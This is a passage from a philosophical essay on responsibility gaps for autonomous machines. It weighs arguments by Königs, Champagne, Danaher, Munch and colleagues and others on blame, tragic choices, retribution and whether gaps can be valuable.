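The proof also holds autonomy fixed, although people choose how much to grant. They can give the agents less freedom, or break the loop by preventing the agents from adapting to a reviewer's responses during a decision. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency and audits cannot solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But if better explanations let a supervisor work out what an agent believes, the agent's autonomy score falls, so the theorem does not rule out explanations that help enough.

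On balance, the theorem supports Johnson's view that gaps come from human decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga identify choices that would avoid a gap, whereas refuting her would require showing that one would arise whatever people chose. The theorem also gives Matthias some support, because anyone who accepts all four rules and releases a system above the threshold cannot close the gap afterwards by writing a better policy on who is responsible.

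The completeness rule is also open to doubt because it requires someone to be responsible for every type of outcome, which leaves no room for pure accidents, such as a storm that flattens a house. If some harms caused by machines are accidents too, we need to know why it would be bad for no one to be responsible for them.

### What is bad about having no one to blame

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who worry about gaps to say when they occur and why they matter. He imagines an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted or controlled what it did, but she is to blame because she took no care. He argues that gaps can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. He asks for an example of conduct that would be blameworthy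 with an ordinary machine but that a machine's autonomy could excuse.

A programmer who releases ordinary elevator software without checking all the instructions may be careless. Someone who trains a neural network has no such instructions to check, so she is not careless if she has tested it as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably expect.

A common worry about responsibility gaps is that developers will take less care if no one can fairly blame them, punish them or make them pay for harm. Königs replies that careless developers can still face all three, because a gap arises only when people have been careful.

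That is right in principle, but courts and the public have to tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a test costs a company $100,000 and would prevent an expected $300,000 of harm to other people. If victims can prove carelessness and recover their losses only one time in five, a company that skips the test expects to pay $60,000. It saves $40,000 by skipping the test and claiming that nobody could have predicted what the machine did. Königs acknowledges that with new technology it is hard to say how much care is enough, and that some people will escape blame they deserve. Making the company pay whether or not it was careless would restore its incentive to run the test without blaming anyone unfairly.

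Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles no one makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers no one. He argues that if responsibility is good, its absence must be bad. Königs had anticipated this in a footnote, saying that if gaps are bad by definition, he would deny that they exist. Defining gaps as bad does not help us decide whether a death that is no one's fault is worse when a machine causes it than when a falling tree does.

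Champagne also argues that blame cannot make developers more careful if a machine is truly autonomous, because they have no say in what it does. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that choose their own direction. He suggests that if a police officer fired this gun and a bullet went its own way, we could not fairly hold the officer responsible. But an officer who fired it in a busy street would be to blame precisely because he could not tell where the bullets would go.

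Champagne uses "autonomy" to mean something like free will. An article on AIhub points out that no current AI system can give itself moral laws and act on them, which is what Kantian philosophers mean by autonomy. Developers of existing systems affect how often those systems cause harm. Champagne grants that Matthias's learning elevator will tend to keep waits short.

### Letting machines make tragic choices

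Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap. He calls a choice tragic when it is between moral obligations and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, will fail someone she had a duty to save. Danaher follows Bernard Williams in comparing this to a conflict between desires, which can persist after you choose. If you spend the summer in Aruba instead of New York, you may go on wishing that you had gone to New York, whereas you stop believing that your wedding was on a Friday once you learn that it was on a Saturday.

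People cope with a tragic choice by pretending there was no conflict, by handing the choice to someone else, or by making it themselves and living with the guilt and blame. Handing it over usually just moves the burden to someone else, as when Facebook pays moderators to look at traumatic material so that its users do not have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks this helps only if we accept that no one is responsible for the result, because otherwise the burden returns to whoever delegated the choice.

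Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions. A lottery could also spare the doctor, but he thinks lotteries suit only cases where competing claims are about equally strong. Dividing a budget among hospitals, for instance, requires someone or something to weigh many unequal claims.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci thinks that people who delegate a decision keep their responsibility for it. Danaher illustrates this view with hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget among treatments. If something goes wrong, Di Nucci would hold them as responsible as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that the managers may have been right to delegate, and would not have deserved blame for making such a hard choice themselves. The point about blame is convincing, but it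 weakens the case for using the machine. If the managers would not have deserved blame anyway, we could stop blaming them without using a machine. The machine might still have some value in sparing them guilt and sleepless nights.

A machine does not remove the tragic choice either, because whoever sets its goal has to make that choice. Suppose the doctor's two patients will both die without the only ventilator. With it, the 80-year-old has a 90% chance of living another five years, and the 50-year-old has a 60% chance of living another thirty. A machine that maximises the chance of saving a life would pick the 80-year-old, while one that maximises expected years of life would pick the 50-year-old, who would gain 18 expected years rather than 4.5. The person who sets the goal chooses for strangers they may never meet, which is probably easier to live with.

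Some defenders of algorithms think this is an advantage, because programmers have to state how they have balanced competing values. Danaher accepts that programmers can state the balance, but says they could also design a system that hides it. That would protect the designers at the expense of the patients' families, who could not find out how the hospital had chosen or argue that it should choose differently. It would also help anyone who wanted to pass off an ordinary bad decision as a tragic one. Danaher wants transparent discussion before anyone delegates, to guard against such people, but that discussion is hard to have if nobody has stated how the values are balanced.

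### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, give a reason to welcome gaps that does not depend on tragic choices. In their example, a government must decide whether officials or an AI system will judge applications for financial aid. The two are equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes, so the same number of people wrongly go without help either way. But when an official makes the mistake, a person is also responsible for doing wrong, which is a further bad thing. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring conclude that the government has a reason to choose the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

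They adopt the philosopher Victor Tadros's idea that doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer. It can lead to punishment, blame and guilt, but they think it is also bad in itself. Suppose two young women, Anna and Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who only defended herself, and no one will ever find out which. Anna's parents would still hope that she was not the attacker.

This is plausible, but it gives the government only a weak reason. An official who refuses an application because of misleading records is not culpable for this honest mistake, so the AI system at most spares her some unfair blame. Suppose the officials decide 1,000 applications and get 50 wrong, ten of them through carelessness. The AI system then prevents ten acts of wrongdoing, not 50. It also removes 950 occasions on which an official would have done the right thing.

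Munch and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that doing right makes a person's life better, but they reply that doing wrong may matter more. In this example, however, one careless refusal would have to matter more than 95 correct decisions. They add that if officials were right only four times in ten, the wrong decisions would outweigh the right ones even if each counted equally. That is true, but a government should not use officials or software with such a record.

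Munch and colleagues also describe two racist recruiters who reject Black applicants, one with pleasure and the other out of habit. Neither feels any guilt, so Danaher's argument does not apply, but Munch and colleagues think both recruiters' lives would go better if software did the job. Their lives might go slightly better, but the recruiters would be no less racist, and protecting applicants is a far better reason to replace them.

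The argument is stronger when an employer puts decent people in a position where they are likely to do wrong. The caseworker with 300 decisions a day, for example, may sign a false statement about what she checked. Software that did not need her signature would spare her that, as would hiring more caseworkers, which would also help the applicants.

### What people lose when there is no one to hold responsible

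In a footnote, Munch and colleagues list several reasons for wanting to know who is responsible for a mistake: to punish someone, prevent further mistakes, compensate the people harmed or give them an explanation. Only punishment normally requires someone to be culpable. The benefits office could use software and still employ an official to look into refusals, explain them and correct the wrong ones. She would be answerable without being at fault, so this would keep most of what Munch and colleagues value about the gap. Without her, a family wrongly refused benefits might have nobody to ask, and the office might never discover its mistake.

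Explanations are also relevant to Sparrow's claim that killing an enemy when no one is responsible shows disrespect. Königs answers that saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that there are other ways to express it. A government could build a monument to people killed by autonomous weapons, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. These are reasonable ways to honour the dead, but a family would still not know why their son died. Someone could find out and tell them without accepting any blame.

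Punishment is harder to replace. In an earlier paper, *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher argues that people who suffer harm naturally look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. He cites evidence that all human societies practise punishment, that people in experiments will punish someone who breaks a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and that they fit the punishment to how blameworthy the person seems. As robots cause more harm, people will keep looking for someone to punish. But the robots cannot deserve punishment, and Danaher thinks the people who made them will not deserve it either. Strict liability or an insurance fund can compensate victims, but neither can provide someone who deserves to be punished.

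This *retribution gap* is wider than a gap in blame, because Danaher thinks ordinary negligence does not justify retribution. An engineer who overlooked a test may deserve criticism and have to pay for the harm, but in his view she deserves to suffer for it only if she was grossly negligent or reckless, or intended the harm.

Danaher worries that people may lose trust in the law if it leaves them with no one to punish. Königs replies that courts can still punish careless people to deter others, which may satisfy some of the demand for punishment. He does not think the law should cater to the rest, and he finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness so that people have someone to blame.

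He is right that a wish to punish does not make anyone guilty. But people will still want to punish someone even if philosophers disapprove, and Danaher warns in his later paper that they may punish someone who had little control over the machine. A thorough investigation is the best protection for that person. It may find someone who was reckless. If it does not, the family may find it easier to accept that nobody deserves punishment, provided that the investigators had the power to discover whether anyone did.
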